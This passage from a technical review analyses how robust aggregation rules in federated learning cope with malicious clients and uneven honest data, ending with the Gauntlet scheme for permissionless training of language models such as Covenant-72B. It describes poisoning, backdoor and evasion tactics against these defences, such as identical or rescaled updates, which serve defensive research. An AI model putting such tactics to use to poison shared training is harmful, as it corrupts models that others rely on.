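At $B = 2$, increasing the number of malicious clients from 10 to 16 in 100 multiplies the smallest error a defence can guarantee by 16. With 10 malicious clients in 100, that error rises without limit as $B^2$ approaches 8.

Allouah and colleagues proved a nearly matching guarantee. If an aggregation rule has coefficient $\kappa$ and $\kappa B^2 < 1$, training reaches an average squared gradient of at most about $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. The smallest possible coefficient is $f/(n-2f)$, or 1/8 when 10 of 100 clients are malicious. With it, the guarantee equals $G^2$ times the factor in the table. They knew of no rule that achieved the smallest coefficient exactly, although some came within a constant factor.

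A 2023 study compared the theory with practice, using handwritten digits and ten honest clients that each held images of only one digit. One to nine malicious clients sent reversed gradients. The server applied a step meant to reduce the differences between clients, then combined the updates with Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or the geometric median. All four methods failed once malicious clients exceeded a quarter of the total. Giving each client only one digit is an extreme division of the data, and the threshold could differ with other attacks or datasets.

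The formula is hard to use as a safety margin because a server seldom knows $B$. Allouah and colleagues could estimate $G$ and $B$ only roughly in their own experiment, even with access to every honest client. A server that assumes the usual limit of one half may therefore be relying on a guarantee that does not hold for its clients' data.

### More data per client

In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) consider this breakdown point too pessimistic for some tasks. They studied regression, in which a model predicts numbers, and had each honest client compute its gradient from $\tau$ new examples in every round. They derived $B$ from how the data are generated instead of assuming a value for it.

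In this setting, $B^2$ is of the order of $1/\tau$. With enough examples per client, $B^2$ becomes so small that training can withstand any share of malicious clients below one half. The aggregation rule still needs a coefficient of the order of $f/n$, which rules out the plain median.

More examples also reduce the error from noisy labels, but they do not make honest clients agree. If the correct model differs between clients, an error remains that is proportional to $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between their correct models. This remaining error behaves like $G^2$ in the earlier bound.

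The result assumes that all honest clients' inputs have the same basic statistics. That excludes the 60 spam-filter clients that never receive the word, since more emails from them would still contain no information about its weight. The result therefore suits hospitals with similar patients better than keyboards in different languages.

More examples per client may not help at all if clients' data can be arbitrary. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a worst-case limit for training that must withstand malicious clients and protect each client's privacy. The limit does not depend on the number of examples per client, because each client could hold many copies of a single example.

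### Models large enough to fit every client

Another way round the impossibility result is to use a model with enough parameters to suit all honest clients at once. Karimireddy and colleagues express this as the condition that $G = 0$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\|\nabla L_k-\nabla L_H\|^2 \le B^2\,\|\nabla L_H\|^2$$

At the parameters that minimise the honest clients' combined loss, the right-hand side is zero. Every honest client's own gradient must therefore be zero, so none of their updates would change the model. As training approaches this point, honest updates become smaller and more alike, which makes a seriously damaging malicious update easier to recognise. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* describes the same effect for losses that each have a single minimum, where malicious clients cannot deviate without standing out.

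The two situations with the ten hospitals cannot both arise under this condition. If all ten were honest, a single model would have to suit both the nine hospitals whose best value is 0 and the one whose best value is 10, and a model with one parameter cannot do that. A model with more parameters might use one value for ordinary patients and another for the tenth hospital's patients.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the error then falls to zero with enough training, provided that

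$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With 10% malicious clients and $c = 1$, $B^2$ has to be below 1/6. The requirement can be much stricter, since the smallest $c$ that their proof gives for the geometric median is 16, which lowers the limit to about 0.01. The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues requires only $\kappa B^2 < 1$, so at the smallest possible coefficient $B^2$ could be as high as 8.

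In a test on handwritten digits, Karimireddy and colleagues found that $B^2$ fell as they widened the layers of their network. Wider networks also reached a lower training loss despite the malicious clients. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, although a lower $B$ does not by itself show that $G$ is zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues consider the condition realistic for most modern deep learning. It seems plausible when clients have different inputs. A large keyboard model can learn both Finnish and Portuguese word endings, because the preceding words show which language the user is typing. But if two users finish "my favorite restaurant is" with different names, adding parameters won't let the model give both answers to the same input.

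Even when the condition holds, it protects only against errors on data that honest clients have. If a backdoor affects only inputs that none of them hold, all their gradients can still be zero. A large model therefore does not defend against the rare-input attacks that clipping failed to stop. Karimireddy and colleagues studied overall accuracy and did not consider backdoors.

### When plain averaging is the better choice

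Plain averaging beat every other rule under the mimic attack with sorted data, although a single oversized update would have ruined the average. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when averaging is preferable. They studied attacks in which malicious clients have false labels but otherwise train exactly as instructed.

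Their comparison depends on two distances. Let $\xi$ be the furthest that any honest client's gradient lies from the honest average, and $A$ the furthest that any poisoned client's gradient lies from it. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the average squared gradient that remains after long training is of the order of

$$\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ with averaging}, \qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ with a robust rule}$$

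where $\rho$ is a coefficient that plays the same role as $\kappa$. Averaging suffers when poisoned clients deviate strongly, whereas a robust rule suffers when honest clients differ. Peng and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, averaging therefore does as well as any method can, apart from constant factors.

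False labels alone can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In a simple image classifier, the brightness of the pixels limits the gradient's norm, and changing a label leaves the pixels as they were. When each class belongs to a single client, honest gradients already differ from one another by nearly as much as this limit allows, so poisoned gradients are not much further from the average than honest ones.

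For the trimmed mean, the error in this case is of the order of $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. Leaving out constants, this is 1.6 times the error of averaging when 10% of clients are poisoned, and 25 times when 40% are.

In their 2024 experiments, Peng and colleagues used ten clients, one of them poisoned. With a simple classifier and digit images that were IID across clients, averaging was clearly the worst rule. When each client held images of only one digit, averaging was the best, although no rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack. The same was true for small neural networks on digits and on colour photographs, where the trimmed mean failed.

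Peng and colleagues also varied both the unevenness of the data and the proportion of false labels. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, averaging did best at every proportion of false labels tested. At 0.03, it did best unless all the poisoned client's labels were false. These clear wins for averaging came at values well below the usual range, which make the data much more uneven than in most studies.

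The theorem does not apply to an attacker who can send any update, because $A$ is then unbounded. To rely on the theorem, a server has to ensure that clients train as agreed, for instance through attestation. Without such a check, the server cannot know whether an attacker is using false labels or sending +12.

### Attackers hidden by honest differences

Differences between honest clients help hide attackers who choose their updates freely. Khan and colleagues measured this effect in 2025, with the trimmed mean as the defence and pictures of clothing as the data. They divided the data among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, in two ways. One was a Dirichlet division, and the other sorted clients into groups that each held more of one class, so clients in the same group had similar data.

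| Division of the data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the attack by Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, slightly different | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, very different | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 86% | 59% |

Moving from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points without an attack, but by 21 points with one. Most of the harm in this test therefore came from attackers exploiting the differences between honest clients. A stronger attack, which recalculates its harmful change in every round, lowered accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 51%.

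The division into groups was less damaging, even at its most uneven setting. Khan and colleagues explain that clients within each group are much alike, whereas a Dirichlet division makes every client different from the rest. The Dirichlet division therefore scatters honest updates more widely, which makes a malicious one harder to distinguish from them. As a result, a defence can have very different chances of success in two experiments that are both described as using heterogeneous data.

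About half of the 50 defence papers surveyed used IID data, which satisfies the defences' assumption about clients. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how the defences perform across hospitals or phones whose data differ.

### Honest clients with rare data

When a rule gives up accuracy to resist attackers, the loss does not fall equally on everyone. Peng and colleagues include a short proof that shows why. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1, and the server has to withstand two malicious clients. There are at least two possibilities:

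- The eight clients that sent 0 are honest. They agree perfectly, so a rule whose error depends only on honest differences has to return exactly 0.
- The two clients that sent 1 are honest, as are six of those that sent 0. The honest average is 0.25, but the rule returns 0 again because it received the same updates.

A rule that completely rejects the two attackers in the first case must also completely ignore the two honest clients in the second. More generally, a rule designed to withstand a given number of attackers must exclude any honest minority of that size or smaller.

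A hospital that specialises in a rare disease has data unlike most other clients', as do the few phones whose owners write in Finnish. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that an unusual update may be a valuable source of specialised data. Defences that discard unusual updates are therefore most likely to exclude the clients with information that nobody else has.

Average accuracy can hide the loss, as with the seven rare digits. Khan and colleagues found a similar effect under attack. They trained a classifier on colour photographs with the trimmed mean, first with all ten classes equally common and then after removing 90% of the pictures from every class but one:

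| Accuracy | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, under attack | Unbalanced, no attack | Unbalanced, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71% | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Average over the ten classes | 71% | 43% | 52% | 27% |
| The common class | 76% | 17% | 86% | 64% |

The unbalanced model had higher overall accuracy after the attack, at 48% compared with 43%. But while the common class kept three quarters of its accuracy, the other nine lost about half of theirs, falling from an average of about 48% to 23%. Part of the gap between classes existed before the attack, because the model had a tenth as many pictures of the rare ones to learn from.

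Accuracy also varied between clients. With handwritten characters from 300 writers, the trimmed mean gave an overall accuracy of 82% without an attack, and most writers' results were close to that. Under attack, overall accuracy fell to 66%, and most writers' results were below that. Only 4% of the surveyed papers reported results for individual clients, so the rest could have missed cases where a defence worked on average but failed clients with unusual data.

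## Defences built for clients that differ

A defence can work without requiring every honest client to resemble the global model. The server can blend clients' updates before comparing them, sort clients into groups, learn from earlier rounds what is normal, or let each client keep its own model. Each method replaces similarity with another assumption, because the server cannot always tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data by their updates alone.

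### Averaging random groups first

Krum and the median follow the majority and ignore everyone else. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called bucketing, which has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups of $s$ and averages each group.
3. It applies an ordinary robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages.

Suppose 20 clients train a model with one parameter. Nine honest clients send +1 and nine send −1, so the honest average is 0. Two malicious clients copy the +1. The median of the 20 updates is then +1, which is wrong for half of the honest clients. If the server first averages the updates in random pairs, each pair of opposite updates averages to 0. The median of the ten pair averages is exactly 0 in more than 98% of the possible pairings and 0.5 in the rest.

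If the average squared distance between two honest updates is $\rho^2$, the average squared distance between the means of two all-honest groups of $s$ clients is only about $\rho^2/s$. But one malicious client corrupts its whole group's mean, so a malicious share of $\delta$ among clients can become a share of $s\delta$ among groups.

Larger groups also have a drawback. Suppose the two malicious clients send +1,000 instead. With pairs, they spoil at most two of the ten groups, and the median still falls among the averages of the unspoiled groups. With groups of five, there are only four groups, and 79% of the time the two attackers land in different ones. Half the groups are then spoiled, and the median rises to about 100.

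The server must therefore choose $s$ based on how many attackers it expects. The proofs for Krum require fewer than a quarter of the groups to be malicious, and those for the two kinds of median require fewer than half. With 10% malicious clients, that allows groups of two for Krum and four for the medians. The squared error is then of the order of $\delta\rho^2$, the best any rule can achieve, but the proof for the coordinate-wise median adds a factor equal to the number of parameters.

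Using groups of two, Karimireddy and colleagues repeated two of their 2020 experiments on sorted digits. One tested the mimic attack, with 5 of 25 clients malicious, and the other tested rare digits with no attackers.

| Rule | Mimic attack, alone | Mimic attack, with bucketing | Rare digits, alone | Rare digits, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Krum | 37% | 53% | 90% | 93% |
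| Coordinate-wise median | 64% | 79% | 80% | 96% |
| Geometric median | 79% | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| Centred clipping | 92% | 93% | 99% | 99% |

With bucketing, the models trained with the two medians learned at least some of the rare digits they had missed before. Krum improved under the mimic attack even though up to 40% of the groups could have contained an attacker, well above the 25% limit in its proof. Krum still did far worse than plain averaging.

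Bucketing could also be combined with a weaker form of secure aggregation, since the server needs only the total for each group. But a total over two clients hides much less than a total over a thousand.

### Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours

Random grouping can spread a malicious update's influence to honest clients. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoided this by choosing the groups according to distance. If the server allows for $f$ malicious clients among $n$, nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

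$$y_k = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N(k)} \Delta_j$$

Here $N(k)$ is the set of those $n-f$ clients. The server then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates.

With the same 20 clients and $f = 2$, mixing replaces each update with the average of the 18 updates nearest to it. If the two attackers send +1,000, the 18 updates nearest to any honest one are the honest ones, so every honest update becomes 0 and the median is 0. If the attackers send +1 instead, the updates at +1 become 0.22 and those at −1 become 0, so the median is 0.22. Bucketing usually came closer to the correct answer in that case, but mixing gives the same result every time and keeps extreme values out of honest clients' averages.

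The guarantee uses the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which relates a rule's squared error to the spread of honest updates. After mixing, a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has a new coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

For a rule with $\kappa = 1$ and one malicious client in 100, the bound is 0.16. With ten malicious clients it is 1.8, which is worse than the rule's coefficient without mixing. The theorem shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers when that share is small, but at 10% the evidence that mixing helps has to come from experiments.

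In 2023, Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$). They tried five attacks and recorded the highest accuracy each model reached during training. The table gives the result under the most damaging attack. Without attackers, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
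|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Bucketing made the geometric median's worst result worse. Even with groups of two, four attackers can spoil four of the nine groups, leaving an honest majority of only five to four.

Mixing was not the best defence against every attack. Under the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the geometric median alone reached 92%, compared with 81% after mixing. When attackers reversed their gradients, bucketing followed by the geometric median reached 91%, compared with 86% for mixing. A server operator who knew which attack to expect could sometimes choose a better method than mixing, but operators usually do not know this.

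Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of clients. This is about the same as for Krum and easily manageable for 17 hospitals, but a round with 1,000 phones requires about 500,000 comparisons, each across all the model's parameters. The server must also estimate $f$ and read individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

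Mixing cannot help when clients differ too much, because the breakdown point of $1/(2+B^2)$ applies to every method. Below that point, mixing can cope with extreme differences. In a small regression test, also from 2023, Allouah and colleagues gave each of seven honest clients a single, different data point and added three malicious clients. Training with mixing and the trimmed mean still succeeded.

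### Several groups with a model each

Bucketing and mixing assume that one model should serve everyone. If honest clients fall into a few distinct groups, such as keyboards in different languages, the server can instead train a model for each group. Ghosh, Hong and colleagues proposed such a method in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019). Each client trains a model on its own data. The server then clusters these models with a method that tolerates outliers, and uses a robust rule to train a separate model within each cluster.

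Honest clients now have to resemble the other members of their group rather than the whole population. The server compares the Finnish keyboards only with one another, so they no longer look like outliers.

Attackers gain more by joining an honest group than by forming their own, since no honest client uses the model that the server trains for a group of attackers. Suppose that of 100 clients, 55 write in English, 30 in Portuguese and 5 in Finnish, and the other 10 are malicious. If all the attackers imitate Finnish writers while the server forms the groups, they will outnumber the honest members of the Finnish group two to one, and a robust rule applied within that group will favour the attackers' updates. If they all join the English group instead, they will make up only about 15% of it.

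Clustering limits how many clients an attack can reach, but it makes the smallest groups easier to take over. Small groups also have less data to train on, and the server has to estimate how many groups there are.

### Telling a small honest group from a malicious one

To combine the groups into one model, the server has to decide which to trust. The simplest rule keeps the largest group, which excludes every honest minority. Some newer defences judge a group by how closely its members agree, but some of these treat close agreement as a good sign and others as a bad one.

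Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, assumes that malicious models are more scattered than honest ones. The server compares each layer of a client's local model, $W_k^{(l)}$, with the same layer of the global model, $W^{(l)}$, and computes one number per layer:

$$V_k^{(l)} = \frac{\langle W_k^{(l)},\, W^{(l)}\rangle}{\|W^{(l)}\|}$$

For each client, the server computes how far the local model's layers extend in the direction of the corresponding global layers. It clusters clients by these numbers, discards the cluster whose members agree least, and averages the rest. An encryption scheme lets the server compute the numbers without seeing the local models.

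In tests with 20 clients, SRFed was strongest when half of them were malicious and labelled zeros as fours. When the digits were divided unevenly among clients ($\alpha = 0.2$), the model trained with SRFed still recognised about 70% of zeros, while those trained with the six other methods recognised almost none. Overall accuracy with those six methods stayed above 80%, so an ordinary accuracy test could have missed the attack. SRFed did less well on colour photographs at $\alpha = 0.2$, where accuracy on the targeted class fell as the number of attackers grew.

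The only other attack Lu tried added random noise to the malicious models. Noise scatters models, so this test suited SRFed's assumption, but the coordinate-wise median also kept its accuracy on digits above 90% when 30% or more of the clients added noise.

An attacker who knows the rule could have all its clients send the same model. These models would agree perfectly, so the server would keep them. The attacker could also hide changes at right angles to the global model. If a layer of the global model is (1, 0), the local layers (1, 0) and (1, 5) both give a value of 1. SRFed also discards a cluster in every round, so it excludes honest clients even when nobody attacks.

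Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, make the opposite assumption, that malicious updates cluster more tightly than honest ones. They also require the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. The method works as follows:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and represents each update as a point on that plane.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and uses one of the shorter ones as a radius.
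3. It joins points that have enough neighbours within that radius into clusters, and selects the cluster that contains the known honest clients or lies closest to them.
4. It removes members of this cluster that are more than three radii from every known honest client, but keeps isolated points for now.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the cluster. The server clusters again, so that these points can connect isolated honest clients to the rest.
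6. It averages the real updates in the final cluster and discards everything else.

The artificial points are meant to protect honest clients with unusual data, but removing these points lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points in a news-recommendation test with 10% malicious clients.

With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg kept accuracy on colour photographs at 80% to 82% under three attacks. The other methods fell to 20% or lower, except FLTrust, which reached 79% under one attack. With 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg's advantage was much smaller. The clustering method FLGuardian scored 80.0% to 80.4% on the same photographs, compared with EnCAgg's 80.6% to 81.9%, and slightly outperformed it on digits under the Min-Max attack.

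EnCAgg probably succeeds against a malicious majority in large part because the server knows that certain clients are honest. The server could also train on those clients alone, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare EnCAgg with this option. They also do not report how unevenly they divided the data, so it is hard to tell from their results how much honest clients can differ before the method fails.

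EnCAgg was also tested against an attacker who knows the rule. This attacker keeps malicious updates close to honest ones on the two-dimensional plane and makes harmful changes in the remaining directions, which the clustering ignores. EnCAgg kept 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. However, plain averaging kept 95.5% and 73.1% under the same attack, whereas one of the older attacks had reduced it to 13% on digits with 60% malicious clients. The adaptive attack may therefore have been too weak to reveal the defence's limits.

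The server cannot tell whether a group of clients is honest from how closely their updates agree, because attackers can choose how much their own updates differ. They can send identical updates to pass SRFed's check, or add random differences to look more like the honest clients in EnCAgg. Clients already known to be honest are better evidence, provided they include every kind of honest client. If the server knows only English writers to be honest, EnCAgg may still reject the Finnish group. To recognise a small honest group reliably, the server needs information from outside the updates, such as a trusted member of that group or suitable test data.

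### Learning what is normal from earlier rounds

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, replace known honest clients with known honest rounds. They assume that no client attacks during the first 5 to 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server compares the directions of the clients' gradients for the model's last layer and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as normal and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities within it. Later, it accepts client $k$, with similarity score $q_k$, only if

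$$\frac{|q_k-\mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where $z$ is a chosen threshold.

The splitting already excludes honest clients during the safe rounds. If 16 of 25 clients write in English and 9 in Finnish, the server will probably treat the English writers as normal and leave the Finnish writers out of the record. GShield allows more variation than a fixed distance limit would, but it still bases its standard on the majority.

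Sameera and colleagues tested only label flipping, in which malicious clients label examples of one class as another. The largest gains were on a network traffic dataset. With 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, the model recognised 77% of the targeted class, compared with less than 1% under Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. With 15 safe rounds, the figure fell from 77% to 62%.

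On pictures of clothing, the older methods did nearly as well as GShield. After 15 safe rounds, when 25% of clients were malicious, GShield recognised 94.0% of the targeted class and FLAME recognised 93.7%. When 5% were malicious, GShield reached 97.3% and the trimmed mean reached 97.2%.

In all these tests, the safe rounds really were free of attackers. If malicious clients had taken part from the start, the server could have recorded their behaviour as normal. A group of hospitals might begin with partners it has vetted, but an open project has no obvious way to guarantee that its first clients are honest.

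Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, use the server's own past updates instead. They assume that honest training mostly moves the model in a small number of directions, even when individual clients differ. The server keeps the last 50 combined updates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then applies Krum to only the part of each new update that lies along those directions. If $U$ is a matrix containing the directions, the part left over has length

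$$\|\Delta_k - UU^{\top}\Delta_k\|$$

The server rejects an update if this leftover part is longer than 98% of those in its record, and averages the accepted ones.

A record of past combined updates can permanently shut out rare clients. Suppose a keyboard model has one parameter for English and one for Finnish, and all past combined updates changed only the English parameter. If an honest Finnish writer sends an update of (−3, 4), the change to the Finnish parameter is left over, with length 4, so the server rejects the update. The next combined update then also contains nothing from Finnish writers, so the record never includes their changes.

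Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on colour photographs divided very unevenly among 100 clients ($\alpha = 0.1$). Each round used ten clients, two of them malicious in the main comparison. Two of the attacks targeted the method itself. One gradually shifts the record in a harmful direction. The other, called adaptive steering, estimates the usual directions and keeps the leftover part below the server's limit. The table gives accuracy averaged over all training rounds, which is lower than final accuracy:

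| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Gradual shift of the record | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44% | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| Krum | 27% | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| Multi-Krum | 52% | 50% | 47% | 51% |
| Trimmed mean | 55% | 56% | 53% | 45% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 57% | 55% | 40% |

SpectralKrum was much better than Krum, but Multi-Krum did as well or better in nearly every case and took far less computing time. The geometric median was best except under adaptive steering. Tripathi and colleagues write that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds Multi-Krum and an older spectral method against the two targeted attacks. Their figures support this only for the comparison with Multi-Krum under the gradual shift, where the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. They do acknowledge that SpectralKrum gives no consistent advantage when malicious updates lie along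 the usual directions.

The geometric median's good result is surprising, since it had failed on sorted digits. It may have done well here because each round used a different random sample of clients, so the rule did not ignore the same ones every time.

The four recent proposals were tested under quite different conditions:

| System | What it takes as normal | Data | Dirichlet $\alpha$ | Malicious clients | Attack designed against it |
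|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRFed, by Lu | Clusters whose members agree | Digits, colour photographs | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0% to 50% | No |
| EnCAgg, by Zhang and colleagues | Updates near those of known honest clients | Digits, colour photographs, news recommendations | Not reported | 10% and 60%, and 5% to 80% on news | Yes |
| GShield, by Sameera and colleagues | Similarities recorded in safe rounds | Network traffic, clothing, handwritten digits | 0.5 | 5% to 25% | No |
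| SpectralKrum, by Tripathi and colleagues | Directions of past combined updates | Colour photographs | 0.1 | 2 of 10 per round in the main comparison | Yes |

None of these papers compares its system with bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing or centred clipping, so it is unclear whether the newer systems improve on older methods designed for clients that differ. The papers also do not report accuracy for individual clients.

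### A personal model for each client

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, reduced how much each client depends on the global model. Every client helps to train the global model $w$ as usual, but also trains a personal model $v_k$ that never leaves its device. The personal model minimises

$$L_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w\|^2$$

The first term is the loss on the client's own data, and the second penalises distance from the global model. With $\lambda = 0$, the client learns only from its own data. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal model approaches the global one.

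Suppose the best parameter value for client B's data is 3.0 and its loss is $(v-3)^2/2$. An attacker has moved the global parameter to 5.0. B's personal parameter is then

$$v = \frac{3 + 5\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 4.0 for $\lambda = 1$ and 3.18 for $\lambda = 0.1$. A small $\lambda$ therefore protects B from most of the damage. It also means that B learns less from other clients, which matters if B has only a few examples. B can choose $\lambda$ by testing the personal model on some of its own data that it has not used for training.

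Ditto gives each client a personal model, so it does not require honest clients to be alike. It can serve people who need different answers to the same input, such as two keyboard users with different favourite restaurants. In 2021 experiments with attackers who used false labels, random updates or boosted updates, Li and colleagues found that the personal models were generally more accurate than models trained with robust rules alone.

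Personal models do not limit what an attacker can do to the global model. If the global parameter moves to 1,000, B's parameter becomes 93.6 even with $\lambda = 0.1$. B would notice the error and could set $\lambda$ to zero, but would then lose the benefit of training with others. A new client with no data can use only the global model. The server therefore still needs to defend the global model, and Ditto can be combined with any aggregation rule.

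Ditto is also weak against backdoors that use inputs a client never has. If an attacker changes a spam filter's weight for a word that does not occur in B's emails, only the second term affects that weight in B's personal model. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the personal model that minimises the total therefore has the same weight for that word as the global model.

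## Language models trained by strangers over the internet

Companies usually train large language models on thousands of processors in one data centre. A few developers have instead used strangers' machines, linked by ordinary internet connections. If anyone can join, the developers cannot choose the participants or inspect their machines, so they need several defences at once.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such combination, called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. The participants, called peers, are the clients. A program called the validator evaluates their updates and publishes a list of the ones to use. Every peer then applies the listed updates to its own full copy of the model.

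Other researchers have proposed checking untrusted work by recomputing part of it. Gauntlet instead measures how useful each update is. It does not require an exact computation, because peers should be free to improve on the standard method, for instance by training on more text.

### How Gauntlet scores a peer

The validator first runs quick checks on many peers. An update has to arrive within a short window at the end of the round and have the right dimensions and data type. Each peer also sends two parameters from every array in its copy of the model, and the validator compares these $N$ numbers with its own:

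$$\text{SyncScore}_p = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|w_i^{\text{validator}} - w_i^{p}\big|$$

In each round, training moves every parameter up or down by the learning rate $\alpha$, so the score is roughly the number of rounds between the two models. A peer fails if its score exceeds 3.

A slower test covers a few randomly chosen peers. The validator tries out peer $p$'s update $\Delta_p$ and measures how far the loss falls on some text $D$:

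$$s_p(D) = L(w_t; D) - L\big(w_t + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_p);\, D\big)$$

The trial step $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate because one update is noisier than an average of many. Even so, Lidin and colleagues found that a peer's result varied widely from round to round, but the ranking of peers within a round was more consistent. The validator therefore uses only the ranking, which it turns into a long-term rating $R_p$ with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.

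The validator also assigns each peer its own text $D_p$ in every round. It checks whether the peer's update helps more on this text than on random text, and keeps a running average of the answers:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s_p(D_p) - s_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

The average starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. Whenever a peer fails the quick checks, the validator multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its previous value. The peer's overall score is $P_p = \mu_p R_p$.

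### An honest peer and a copier

Peers can download one another's updates before the round ends, so a peer could copy someone else's update and collect a payment without training. Suppose A trains honestly and B copies A's update in every round. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose the validator has tested both peers 20 times:

| | A, honest | B, copies A |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fall in loss on random text | 0.010 | 0.010 |
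| Typical fall in loss on the peer's assigned text | 0.014 | 0.009 or 0.011, by chance |
| Result of the comparison | +1 | +1 or −1, about equally often |
| $\mu_p$ after 20 tests | 0.88 | close to 0 |
| Rating $R_p$ | 30 | 30 |
| Overall score $P_p$ | 26 | close to 0 |

If B copies A's update, the two are equally good, so a loss test on random text cannot distinguish them. But A never trained on the text that the validator assigned to B, so the copied update has no particular advantage on that text. Comparing an update's results on assigned and random text therefore helps detect copying, including by someone who registers twice and sends one update under both names. The comparison is less strict with a peer that copies an update and adds a little training of its own, because only the sign of the difference between the two results counts.

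### From scores to a new model

Payments depend on the square of a peer's lead over the lowest score:

$$x_p = \frac{(P_p - P_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (P_k - P_{\min})^2}$$

One peer that is ten points above the minimum earns ten times the combined earnings of ten peers that are each one point above it. This encourages people to pool their processors in one strong peer. It also makes fake identities less profitable, though that will not deter an attacker who does not care about money.

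The 15 peers with the highest scores each get a weight of 1/15 in the new model, and the rest get none. Gauntlet scales their updates to the same norm, averages them and takes the sign:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{15}\sum_{p\in\text{top 15}} \frac{\Delta_p}{\|\Delta_p\|}\Big)$$

Taking the sign limits how far the model moves, but if updates did not have equal norms, a peer could multiply its update by a million and decide the direction of almost every parameter it changes. Lidin and colleagues expect badly scaled updates to do poorly in the loss test as well. That seems doubtful when a peer simply multiplies its update by a positive number, because the trial step also uses only the signs, which stay the same.

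In the live run, peers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The validator tested five peers per round. On three standard benchmarks, the model scored within half a percentage point of one that the researchers had trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The comparison is rough because nobody controlled how much text the peers used. They used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

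### Covenant-72B

Much of the same team then used Gauntlet for a far larger model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the hardware could take part, but the requirement was high, at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors per peer. At least 70 peers took part over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time and 16.9 contributed to each new model, with a maximum of 20.

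Peers trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. The new model was an average of the updates, without the final sign step, so limiting their norms mattered more. Gauntlet scaled each update relative to the median norm. With 17 contributors at the median norm, one peer can shift the average by at most a seventeenth of that norm.

The results were close to those of two models of similar size from conventional data centres:

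| Benchmark (accuracy) | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy, easier school science | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
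| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
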